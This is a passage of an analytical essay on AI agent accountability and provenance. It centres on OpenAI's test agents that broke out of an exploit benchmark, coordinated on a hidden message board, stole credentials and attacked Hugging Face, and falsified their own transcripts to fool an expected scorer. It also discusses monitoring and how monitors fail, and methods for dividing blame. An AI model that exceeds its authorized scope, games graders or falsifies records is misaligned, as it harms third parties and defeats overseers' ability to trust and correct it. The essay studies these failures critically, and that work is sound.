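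A host could do more without publishing anyone's name. It could check that the contact address works, forward complaints to it, and suspend an automated account if nobody replies within, say, 48 hours. Either the operator would then have replied to Shambaugh or the agent would have stopped about four days sooner. EU law already requires more of larger online marketplaces, which must collect a trader's name, address and proof of identity before the trader can sell to consumers.

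In the United States, a law called Section 230 generally protects hosts from liability for what their users publish, so making hosts liable for failing in this duty would probably require a new law. Lawmakers would also want to know how often agents attack people like this. In November 2026, Matias (2026) was still asking on social media whether anyone was collecting examples.

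## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

When an AI agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, its operator could at least have told him whose agent it was. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and for about a week OpenAI didn't know the agents were its own.

The other company was Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server programs that process its users' datasets, stole passwords and copied four private collections of code. The agents had got out of a security test inside OpenAI by exploiting flaws in software that the test relied on.

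### A test that many agents couldn't pass

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent has to use one particular flaw in a target program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves it got in. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to find out how much its models could do, and from 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents. It intended each to work alone and without internet access.

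In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both research organisations that evaluate AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave one another messages in a shared internal system. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

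Many of these agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, according to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, the same day as the outside investigation. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

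Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they wrote in their reasoning that an automated scorer would read the transcript of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and for clues about it on Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were motivated more by learning how the scorer worked than by stealing answers, whereas OpenAI's report describes agents looking for solutions online. An AI classifier found that most agents had both interests. It labelled 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined, and found an interest in the scorer in 97 and in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for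 about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

The agents wrongly believed the scorer would check their transcripts, and they broke into Hugging Face to get around that check. OpenAI hadn't set one up, so the agents could have submitted the flags they had calculated and passed.

### How two sets of records identified the attacker

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system but says the company didn't know which model was behind it. Hugging Face had already reconstructed the attacker's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events, so, like Shambaugh, it had a detailed record but couldn't name the source. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions.

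The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems led its staff to ExploitGym. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this discovery his favourite detail of the story. On 21 July OpenAI told the public about the attack.

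This was a success for record-keeping. Neither company could identify the attacker from its own files, but together they did so nine days after the break-in began. That also depended on OpenAI being willing to tell Hugging Face what it had found. The kind of ID that Chan and colleagues proposed might have identified the agents sooner, provided they kept it attached. These agents got into Hugging Face with other people's credentials, so they were already carrying false identification.

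One difficulty in the investigation supports the provenance argument. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from a person planning one. The company had to use GLM-5.2 instead, an open model it could run itself. The same commands can be harmless or dangerous depending on who sends them and why, and the providers lacked that context.

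The record inside OpenAI was enormous but less trustworthy, because the agents had been trying to falsify it. Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which they think cover a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board. The agents had developed a way to appear to run one command while running another. About 7% of the transcripts contain such substitutions, though all the ones the investigators found were small tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the 7% figure unless the two reports are about different logs.

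The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and fail them, so they tampered with the transcripts. Anyone who wants to control AI systems through records of their actions will face the same problem, because the systems have a reason to falsify any record that has consequences for them.

The transcripts were also far too much for people to read, with many running to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind some of the attacking agents. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it failed to spell out that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine diagnostic.

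### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had evidence of trouble well before July. Its report, together with Willison's timeline, gives this sequence:

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training continued, and on 11 June OpenAI began training a more persistent model that could read the messages |
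| 27 June | A security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using a shared system as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 4 to 5 July | The shared system crashed, and responders found that someone or something had gained an administrator's powers over it | OpenAI took the system offline, fixed the flaw, rebuilt it and let security tests resume on 7 July |

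Agents used the rebuilt system to reach the internet again less than two days after it came online. The logs contained other signs, but nobody had connected them. OpenAI's later investigation found that an agent in a training run had used a leaked Hugging Face credential as early as 13 May.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and that the leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't understood how important the message board was.

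Two weeks before the break-in, the responders had traced the alert to the right test and understood roughly what the agents were doing, so missing records can't explain what happened. They then made a bad decision, though it probably seemed more reasonable at the time. As in Frances Walter's case, the information was available, but nobody with the power to act on it did. OpenAI has since promised to define which behaviour requires escalation and who can decide to pause a test, which suggests that neither was clear enough in June.

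Defenders of the provenance argument can fairly say that it includes duties as well as records. But the duty to stop the test would have prevented the attack without new records, since OpenAI could have imposed it with the logs it already had.

### The Medicare portal in Australia

In another case, OpenAI was slow to find and report the incident. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the access in August, notified the Australian government on 10 September and publicly admitted it in October.

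The government therefore heard about the access 84 days after it happened. OpenAI discovered it sometime in August, 44 to 74 days after it happened and 10 to 40 days before the government heard.

The first delay seems more likely to have happened because nobody had checked the records or recognised what they meant than because of a failure of record-keeping. Somebody later dated the access to 18 June, so some record of it must have survived.

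The second delay is harder to excuse. OpenAI may have needed time to confirm what the agent had reached, but in the Hugging Face case it told the victim the same day it linked the break-in to its agents, and told the public the next day. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in by then, so OpenAI had much less to gain from silence.

A legal deadline would help with this part. European data protection law, for example, generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the regulator. But the 72 hours start when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, so such a rule does nothing about the weeks in which nobody has noticed.

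### Who chose Hugging Face

No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions allowed them to use only one flaw in one target program, and they understood this. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). The agent that had suggested the email obeyed.

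The word "tool" does not easily describe all this. The agents divided the work, took assignments from coordinators and changed their plans when something failed. They would score high on all four criteria that Chan and colleagues use.

The agents resemble Harari's rebellious mercenaries more than his knife, but they don't fit his claim that AI has acquired a will to survive. They asked one another to volunteer for experiments that could wreck the volunteer's own task, and many agreed. One coordinator approved such an experiment on condition that the volunteer would "accept permadeath". The agents seem to have wanted a passing score, for themselves or for the group, and to have cared little about continuing to run.

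The case can also be described entirely as a series of human decisions. OpenAI chose a test whose creators had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. It ran the agents with reduced safeguards, gave some of them enough computing time to work for days, and connected them all to a system that didn't isolate its users from one another. It had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

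Training had also sometimes rewarded cheating. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw to reach where the original was stored, copied it exactly and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

OpenAI offers some evidence that the set-up mattered. In preliminary experiments after the attack, the models' tendency to break into surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial products. If that figure holds up, the drop resembles the change in Grok's output after X altered Grok's design. People who configure a system can greatly affect what it does, even when they don't choose its targets.

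I think both readings are correct, because they answer different questions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", a description that wouldn't fit a simple tool like a hammer. This is evidence against the claim that AI has no purposes of its own, at least if "purpose" means a goal that guides behaviour. But the incident also supports the claim that responsibility stays with people. After 5 July, OpenAI had good reason to expect that agents on this test would try to break out again, even though it couldn't have predicted that Hugging Face would be the victim.

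### A complete record of a harmful plan

Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. In response to the provenance argument, safety researchers who see misalignment as the central danger say that a system can leave a complete record of its actions and still pursue harmful ends, and that a record cannot repair irreversible harm.

The agents built a provenance system of their own, which is an odd example of the first half of this reply. During the attack, some of them began publishing cryptographic keys and signing their messages so that others could check who had sent an instruction. Wijk and colleagues found that by the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent a total of 429 signed messages. One planned to sign only high-stakes approvals, to make coordination more trustworthy. If this better provenance had any effect, it helped the agents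 attack.

If every agent had instead carried an ID that named OpenAI and that the agent couldn't remove, Hugging Face could have phoned OpenAI as soon as it noticed the intrusion. OpenAI might then have stopped the test days earlier. That would also have protected OpenAI's own systems, which agents were still breaking into on 19 July. But Hugging Face shut the agents out by itself on 13 July, and the first theft would have happened anyway, because an ID doesn't change what an agent is trying to do.

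The agents' training strongly affected what they tried to do. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model and found that forbidden probing of the surrounding systems had become more frequent as training went on. Better records might have revealed this sooner, but someone would still have needed to know how to train the model differently. This is a strong objection to calling missing provenance the "core" risk.

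Hugging Face could reverse most of the damage by replacing credentials and rebuilding machines, although nobody can make sure that every copy of the stolen data is gone. If agents cut the power to a hospital or helped somebody release a dangerous virus, people could die, and an exact account of the agents' reasoning would help investigators but would not undo those deaths.

Nobody has established whether these agents would have gone that far. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists whether agents would be willing to do worse among the questions METR wants such investigations to answer, but this investigation didn't cover it. In one slightly reassuring case, an agent that could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines decided not to on ethical grounds, but it kept using the credentials it had obtained illegitimately.

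### Monitoring agents while they act

Defenders of the provenance argument can answer that monitoring the records while the agents work lets people intervene before the harm is done, instead of only investigating afterward.

OpenAI now plans to have AI monitors examine the written reasoning and actions of all its models that have access to tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting worrying activity. In severe cases, staff should pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By Willison's account, the agents took almost 13 hours after first getting into Hugging Face's systems to gain control of several of them, so a response within an hour would have been fast enough.

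OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. No outsider has tested this claim, because safeguards were outside the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation. OpenAI had also improved its searches for this sort of behaviour with hindsight, so its monitoring should detect this attack more easily than one its designers haven't studied.

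A large group of agents should be easier to catch than a single agent, because detecting any one of them could be enough to stop the test. If a monitor had only a 1% chance of detecting each of 700 attackers, and those chances were independent, the probability of missing all of them would be 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 0.1%. The chances wouldn't be fully independent, since a trick that hides one agent may also hide its copies.

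False alarms are the bigger problem. If 20,000 agents are running and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the 19,300 harmless ones, staff receive 193 false alarms. They have to decide, perhaps at night, whether to halt work that colleagues have spent weeks preparing. On 27 June, staff received a correct alarm and let the test run.

Monitoring of this kind also depends on agents writing down what they are doing. These agents were very open in their reasoning but worked to falsify the record of their actions. Models that learn to expect someone to read their reasoning may be less open.

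Developers also can't rely on the agents to report one another. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in which an agent even considered alerting a human, and none did. The monitors are also AI models, and they may share GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to adopt the agent's perspective.

Some harms also take less than an hour. An agent may need only one step to publish instructions for a weapon or send a destructive command to a power station. For those cases, developers need barriers that block the action until someone approves it, or models that don't attempt it. And a private operator like MJ Rathbun's is unlikely to employ anyone to watch an agent at night.

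### Accountability as an incentive

The other answer to the safety researchers is that accountability works before the harm as well as after it. A named manager who had to approve the restart on 7 July, and to explain that decision if the agents broke out again, would have had a strong reason to ask what the agents had been writing to each other. Exposure does seem to have changed OpenAI's behaviour, but only after the attack, when the company rebuilt much of its testing system and paused some training.

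But OpenAI had a lot of control over how it was held to account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the formal starting date as 26 June, but almost everything they reviewed came from 7 July or later. The review excluded the earlier training, the safeguards and OpenAI's own response, which someone would need to examine to decide whether the company had been careless.

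OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but they say it redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment. While drafting and editing, they knew that a company might not invite outsiders in again if the experience went badly. They say this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their findings.

One commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed only OpenAI for these terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and independence as the US agency that investigates plane crashes. If AI companies don't volunteer this after serious incidents, the commenter wanted the law to require it, which would remove the need for the company's consent in countries that passed such a law.

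Penalties create a difficulty of their own, because they give companies a reason to hide incidents. Suppose a company would pay a penalty *P* for an incident it admits. If it conceals the incident, there is a probability *q* that somebody finds out, and it then pays *P* plus an extra penalty *C* for the concealment. Admitting is cheaper on average only if

*C* > *P*(1 − *q*)/*q*

If the penalty is €10 million and the chance of discovery is 25%, the extra penalty has to exceed €30 million. If the chance is only 5%, the extra penalty has to exceed €190 million. Records that a company can't quietly delete raise the chance of discovery, so provenance makes a duty to report much easier to enforce.

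Even good incentives only make harm less likely. If they cut the yearly chance of an irreversible disaster from 2% to 0.5%, the chance of at least one in 30 years falls from about 45% to about 14%. That is a very large improvement, but I would still want somebody to work on why the agents attack things.

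## A proposal to calculate responsibility from records

Investigators could describe in detail what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, but they didn't divide the blame among the people who trained the main model, connected the agents to a shared system and let the test resume. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to calculate shares of the blame. It makes an ambitious case for provenance, calling it "the only viable basis" for making responsibility something people can compute and act on.

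They start from a problem with "skills", add-ons that let an agent do more. Each add-on may pass a safety review on its own, yet an agent that combines several of them may break a regulation. No review of a single add-on would have found the problem, and every author can truthfully say that their own part passed. Hu and colleagues conclude that a responsible system needs provenance with three properties:

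- It must be quantifiable, so that people can measure how much each component, and the party behind it, contributed to an outcome.
- It must be traceable, so that every claim about responsibility rests on checked records of what happened and of what each party knew or should have known.
- It must leave the system open to intervention, which means producing the records continuously so that somebody can stop the agent before the harm becomes irreversible.

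They argue that each property needs the others. People can dispute a number if no trace supports it, and a trace that arrives after the harm is too late to prevent it. Their claim that monitoring is inadequate without measured shares of responsibility is less convincing, since stopping a dangerous agent is worthwhile even if nobody yet knows who is at fault.

### From contributions to shares

Suppose a letting agency uses an AI agent to answer tenants' emails. One company developed the agent, someone else wrote the add-on that fetches files, and the agency, as the deployer, decided which files the agent could reach. The agent emails a tenant's bank statements to a stranger. Given everyone's decisions, the probability of such a leak was 0.30.

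Hu and colleagues define a party's causal contribution as follows:

contribution = probability of the harm − probability of the harm with that party's decisions removed

| | Probability of a leak without its decisions | Contribution | Could it foresee the leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.10 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Add-on author | 0.05 | 0.25 | No |
| Deployer | 0 | 0.30 | Yes |

The contributions add up to 0.75, more than the total risk of 0.30, because a leak that needed all three parties' decisions counts in full against each of them.

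It isn't obvious what removing a party's decisions means. Without a developer there would be no agent, so Hu and colleagues suggest neutralising the decisions while keeping the role. Somebody then has to choose what decisions to put in their place. If a very careful developer would have reduced the risk from 0.30 to 0.10, the real developer's contribution is 0.20. If we instead use an average developer, who would have reduced the risk only to 0.25, the contribution is 0.05. We can't tell from logs which comparison is right, because that depends on how carefully developers ought to behave. Courts face much the same question when they decide whether somebody was negligent.

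A party's contribution counts only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. Hu and colleagues judge this by what a reasonably informed actor in that role should have anticipated, so a company can't avoid responsibility by skipping its safety tests and pleading ignorance. In the example, the add-on's author wrote it for a photo archive and had no reason to expect bank statements. The test is all or nothing, so a developer who received two warnings gets the same treatment as one who had no warning but should have foreseen the harm. The calculation also has no term for intention, so the agency's contribution would still be 0.30 if it had wanted the leak.

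The responsibility function turns these contributions into shares between 0 and 1, subject to three conditions:

1. Proportionality: a party's share is proportional to its contribution if it could foresee the harm, and zero if it couldn't.
2. Completeness: the parties' shares and a residual for institutions add up to 1.
3. Non-evasion: a party that contributed to a harm it could foresee always gets a share above zero.

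The residual belongs to institutions that could have closed the gap through standards, certification, monitoring or compensation but failed to. If no institution had the power to do that, nobody bears the residual, and Matthias's responsibility gap remains even though the shares still add up to 1.

These conditions don't determine the shares, because the formula fixes only the ratio of the developer's share to the deployer's, at two to three. The developer could get 0.20 and the deployer 0.30, with a residual of 0.50, or they could get 0.40 and 0.60, with no residual. They could also get 0.002 and 0.003, which would leave institutions with 99.5% of the responsibility. Hu and colleagues write that completeness makes the proportions precise, but it can't, because the residual takes up whatever is left. If the tenants' losses came to €1 million, the developer could owe €200,000 or €400,000 under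 the same rule.

One way to fix the scale is to assign institutions only the contributions of parties who couldn't foresee the harm. The add-on author's 0.25 is a third of the 0.75 total, so institutions would bear 33%, the developer 27% and the deployer 40%. But that choice would need a defense too, because the agency decided to install the add-on and it may be fairer for the agency to bear that third than for the public.

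Hu and colleagues also divide responsibility among "dimensions", such as law, ethics and professional standards, and combine the results using weights. Suppose the developer scores 0.6 on law and 0.1 on ethics. Its overall share is 0.35 if the two count equally, but 0.55 if law has 90% of the weight. They rightly reply to critics that stating the weights openly, instead of hiding them, lets people contest the values behind them. They leave the weights to each field's own governance and want them recorded before deployment. At that point, the tenant whose statements will leak may have no say in them.

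### When either fault would have been enough

Now suppose that the add-on ignored limits on access, that the agency had set no limits anyway, and that either fault alone was certain to cause the leak. The probability of the leak is 1 with both faults present, and it is still 1 if we remove either one. The add-on author and the agency therefore each have a contribution of 1 − 1 = 0, because the other's fault would have caused the leak anyway. The non-evasion condition doesn't help, because it applies only to parties with a positive contribution, so all the responsibility goes to institutions.

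Lawyers have long known this problem. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses two campers whose fires merge and burn down a lodge that either fire would have destroyed. Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened without a person's act, and by that test neither camper is responsible. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019), 100 fishermen share a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more fishermen overfish. If each expects the others to overfish and does so too, each gets a blame score near zero, even though together they wiped out the fish.

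The formula avoids the problem when one party is behind all the faults. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and removing any one of them would have changed very little. But Hu and colleagues assign components to the parties behind them and remove a whole party at a time, so they would remove all 700 agents together. The problem remains when the faults belong to different parties.

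A common repair is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a joint gain or cost. It starts with everyone behaving carefully and adds the parties' actual conduct one at a time, in every possible order. Each party's score is the average amount by which it raises the probability of harm when its turn comes. With two parties, either of whose faults is enough, the calculation is short:

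| Order | Add-on author adds | Agency adds |
|---|---|---|
| Author, then agency | 1 | 0 |
| Agency, then author | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value also corrects double counting. If the leak needed both faults, removing either would prevent it, so each party's contribution would be 1 and the total would be 2. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes the same error in studies of which step made an agent fail. Under Shapley's rule, whichever party comes second adds 1, so averaging over both orders again gives each party 0.5. An equal split is sensible for dividing a bill, but it hides a difference that matters for blame. Either party could have prevented the leak by taking care if it needed both faults, but neither could have prevented it alone if one fault was enough.

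In the original example, calculating the Shapley value also requires the risk for each combination of parties. This calculation assumes that there is no risk when only one party's decisions are in place. The developer adds 0.20 to the risk in the two orders where it comes last, 0.05 in the one order where it follows only the deployer, and nothing in the other three, for an average of 0.45/6 = 0.075. The add-on author's average is 0.10 and the deployer's is 0.125, so the total is exactly 0.30. The developer therefore has 25% of the responsibility, the add-on author 33% and the deployer 42%. If institutions take over the author's third, no part of the scale remains arbitrary. Larger cases require sampling because the number of combinations grows from eight with three parties to more than a million with 20.

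In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) tested both approaches on 545 simulated payment problems with known causes. In 70 of them, either of two faulty messages was enough to cause the loss. Repairing one message at a time identified the cause in none of the 70, while a method using Shapley values identified it in all of them. Sharma built these cases deliberately and used simple programs instead of language models, so the results don't show how often the problem arises in practice.

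Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a different solution. They count the smallest number of other things, *N*, that would have to change before a person's conduct became decisive, and give that person a responsibility of 1/(*N* + 1). If two parties were at fault and either fault alone was sufficient, *N* is 1 and each party gets a half. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each voter gets a sixth. These fractions measure how decisive each person was, but they can't be used to divide a debt because they can add up to more than 1, as the eleven sixths do.

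### What a Shapley value can reward

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) apply the Shapley value to two self-driving cars that crash at a snowy junction because neither brakes. If they had braked, one would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop and the other 60%. The car more likely to stop gets a responsibility score of 0.64, and the other gets 0.24. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that they would have crashed even if both had braked.

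Giving more responsibility to the car that could more easily have prevented the crash is reasonable if snow alone explains the difference between the cars, but less so if somebody had fitted the other car with bad tyres. If the tyres raise that car's chance of failing to stop from 60% to 90%, its score falls from 0.24 to 0.06. A developer could similarly reduce its share of responsibility by building an agent that is hard to stop, unless the calculation also counts that design choice as one of the developer's decisions.

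Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found that Shapley values can also assign a party more blame when it acts better and everyone else acts as before. They suggest another requirement, that nobody should receive more blame merely because information is missing. This protects the innocent, but alone, it would reward a company for keeping no records. European product law does nearly the opposite by letting courts presume a defect if a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence. A reasonable compromise would protect parties from gaps in other people's records but not in their own.

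### Where the probabilities would come from

A causal contribution depends on what would have happened otherwise, which a log does not record. Hu and colleagues accept that nobody can observe this contribution directly and call it a "theoretical anchor". Their experiments test whether software can estimate the risk of failure while an agent is still working, which is easier than measuring a causal contribution.

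The researchers used logs from four benchmarks covering web browsing, customer service, add-on use and command-line work. Their software puts each step into a standard format, learns to sort the steps into a small set of event types, and then scores the unfinished run. In training, an unfinished run counted as a warning case if it later failed and had fewer than a fixed number of steps left. The trained monitors did substantially better than random scores or a language model not trained for the task.

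One version of the monitor reduces its judgement to a set of states that people can read. These are some of the states it found in the web-browsing tasks:

| What the agent was doing | Unfinished runs | Average point in the run | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning to the homepage early | 544 | 25% | 0.857 |
| Making a badly aimed search | 643 | 25% | 0.510 |
| Leaving for an outside search engine | 276 | 40% | 0.434 |
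| Making a search specific to the task | 90 | 50% | 0.038 |

Some of these warnings come early enough to be useful. But if the scores are accurate, about half the alarms over badly aimed searches would be false. In customer service, the highest score among the warning states was 0.357, so nearly two-thirds of those alarms would be false.

The monitors predict failure, but a predictor isn't necessarily a cause. One of the other warning states, with a score of 0.548, is an explicit error message, and hiding that message would hardly help the task succeed. None of the experiments removed a party's decisions and measured the result, so none estimated a causal contribution as Hu and colleagues define it.

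The monitors also learned from failed tasks rather than from harm, so an agent that passed its test by breaking into another company's servers would have counted as a success. Hu and colleagues cite research showing that agents can complete tasks unsafely, so task failure is a strange basis for measuring responsibility for harm.

The paper's worked incident has the same limitation, because it comes from the web-browsing benchmark and nobody was harmed. Hu and colleagues attribute the badly aimed search to the add-on's developer, for not specifying limits on what it retrieved, and the visit to an outside search engine to the platform operator, for not restricting where the agent could go. They assign some responsibility to the agent's developer for not testing the combination, almost none to the user, and the rest to institutions. They don't calculate any contributions or shares. The monitor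 could show that the agent typed a poor search, but the model, the add-on or a vague instruction might have caused it. Hu and colleagues made the important step from the search to the add-on's developer by judgement, without using the formula.

Shah's method comes closer to measuring causes. It returns to one step in an agent's run, has the model make that decision again, lets the run continue, and repeats this many times to see how often the outcome is bad. In an artificial case where two steps were jointly to blame, it gave them Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to nearly the correct total of 0.91. On one benchmark, language models asked to read a transcript and name the faulty step were right about 14% of the time at best.

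But replay needs simulated tools, because repeating the run 200 times with real ones could leak the bank statements again. Replay also tests only steps within the run, while the developer's contribution depends on training decisions made months earlier. Testing those decisions could mean training another model.

A calculation can also assign responsibility only to the causes it includes. Sharma tested a method that could vary an agent's actions but not the messages the agent received. Whenever lost or delayed messages caused a loss, the method attributed it to the agent. These losses totaled $114,383.40, and correcting the actions the method identified would have recovered none of that money.

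### Whether provenance is necessary

Hu and colleagues call explicit provenance "the necessary condition for responsible agentic AI". As part of their legal case, they argue that the presumption of fault in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive couldn't apply to harm from combined components, but the European Commission had already decided to withdraw the proposal.

Compensation doesn't require provenance of this kind, since Moffatt won money from Air Canada without anyone tracing the chatbot's false sentence to its source. When several parties cause one harm, the law can let the victim recover everything from one of them, who then claims the others' shares. A tenant who lost €30,000 could collect all of it from the letting agency. If the records were too poor to show what the developer and the add-on's author had done, the agency would have trouble getting its money back, but the tenant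 would already have been paid.

Ferey and Dehez suggest the Shapley value as a benchmark for this later stage. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), they relate a weighted version of it to an American legal approach that divides damages first by causation and then by responsibility. Hu and colleagues similarly combine contribution with foreseeability.

Exactly how responsibility is divided may matter less for preventing harm than it seems. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* compares the Shapley value with a test that treats an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of acts sufficient for the harm. In its model, both methods give people who might cause harm the right incentives, essentially because both fully compensate the victim.

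Provenance is more important for dividing blame, but how much of it a court needs depends on the rule. Ferey and Dehez describe a fish pond that becomes lethal above 75 units of a chemical. One firm dumps 50 units and two others dump 30 each. The court could divide the damages in several ways:

| Rule | Firm that dumped 50 | Each firm that dumped 30 | What the court needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
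| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | Which firms polluted the pond |
| By quantity | 45% | 27% | Also how much each one dumped |
| Removing one firm at a time | 100% | 0% | Also the lethal level |
| Shapley value | 67% | 17% | Also the lethal level |

The Principles of European Tort Law, a non-binding set of rules drafted by legal scholars, presume equal shares in some cases where nobody can determine who caused which part of the damage. Dividing blame by contribution therefore requires detailed provenance, but blame can be divided more crudely, into equal shares, without it. Even with the most detailed records, the court must still choose between 45% and 67% for the largest polluter.

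Companies can also agree in advance who will be responsible for what. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) calls for suppliers to provide documentation, test results and safety guarantees that their customers can rely on by contract. It also favours licensing, certification and incident reporting. The letting agency could then hold the developer to a promise about access to files without calculating anyone's contribution to the leak. This approach still requires records, but mostly of tests and promises. It works less well for a small agency that has to accept whatever terms a large developer offers.

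Hu and colleagues concede that, without full provenance, people can still identify the responsible parties from a list of who built, deployed or maintained each component. That weakens their claim that provenance is necessary, but the list is a simple form of provenance, and it has to include every responsible party. In the week after the AI agent MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh, nobody could have assigned the agent's operator a share of the responsibility, even with a complete log of its actions, because the operator's name was missing.

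## Whether capability or accountability should come first

The last step of the provenance argument is that records and duties should come before more capable systems. The best support for it comes from examples like identifying who is running an AI agent, which takes seconds when the agent starts but may be impossible a week later. In the autumn of 2026 the heads of leading AI companies began to say that they should slow down, which gives some evidence of what it takes to put anything ahead of capability.

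### The dispute over pace

In September Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve the most capable models, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He gave two reasons: AI had started to speed up the building of the next AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

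1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

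Only coordination would limit capability. The evaluators are an accountability measure, and Amodei puts them first because nobody can trust a promise to go slowly without a way to check it.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk endorsed the essay. He thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Keeping them from the public would not have helped Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it were taking an internal test. Governments were less receptive. According to Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Donald Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times saw the proposal as an attempt to hold China back.

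OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks in August. Heath's (2026) *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* reported that the company was moving resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. In September, after more incidents, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* says it was still unclear after 30 November whether that pause had ended.

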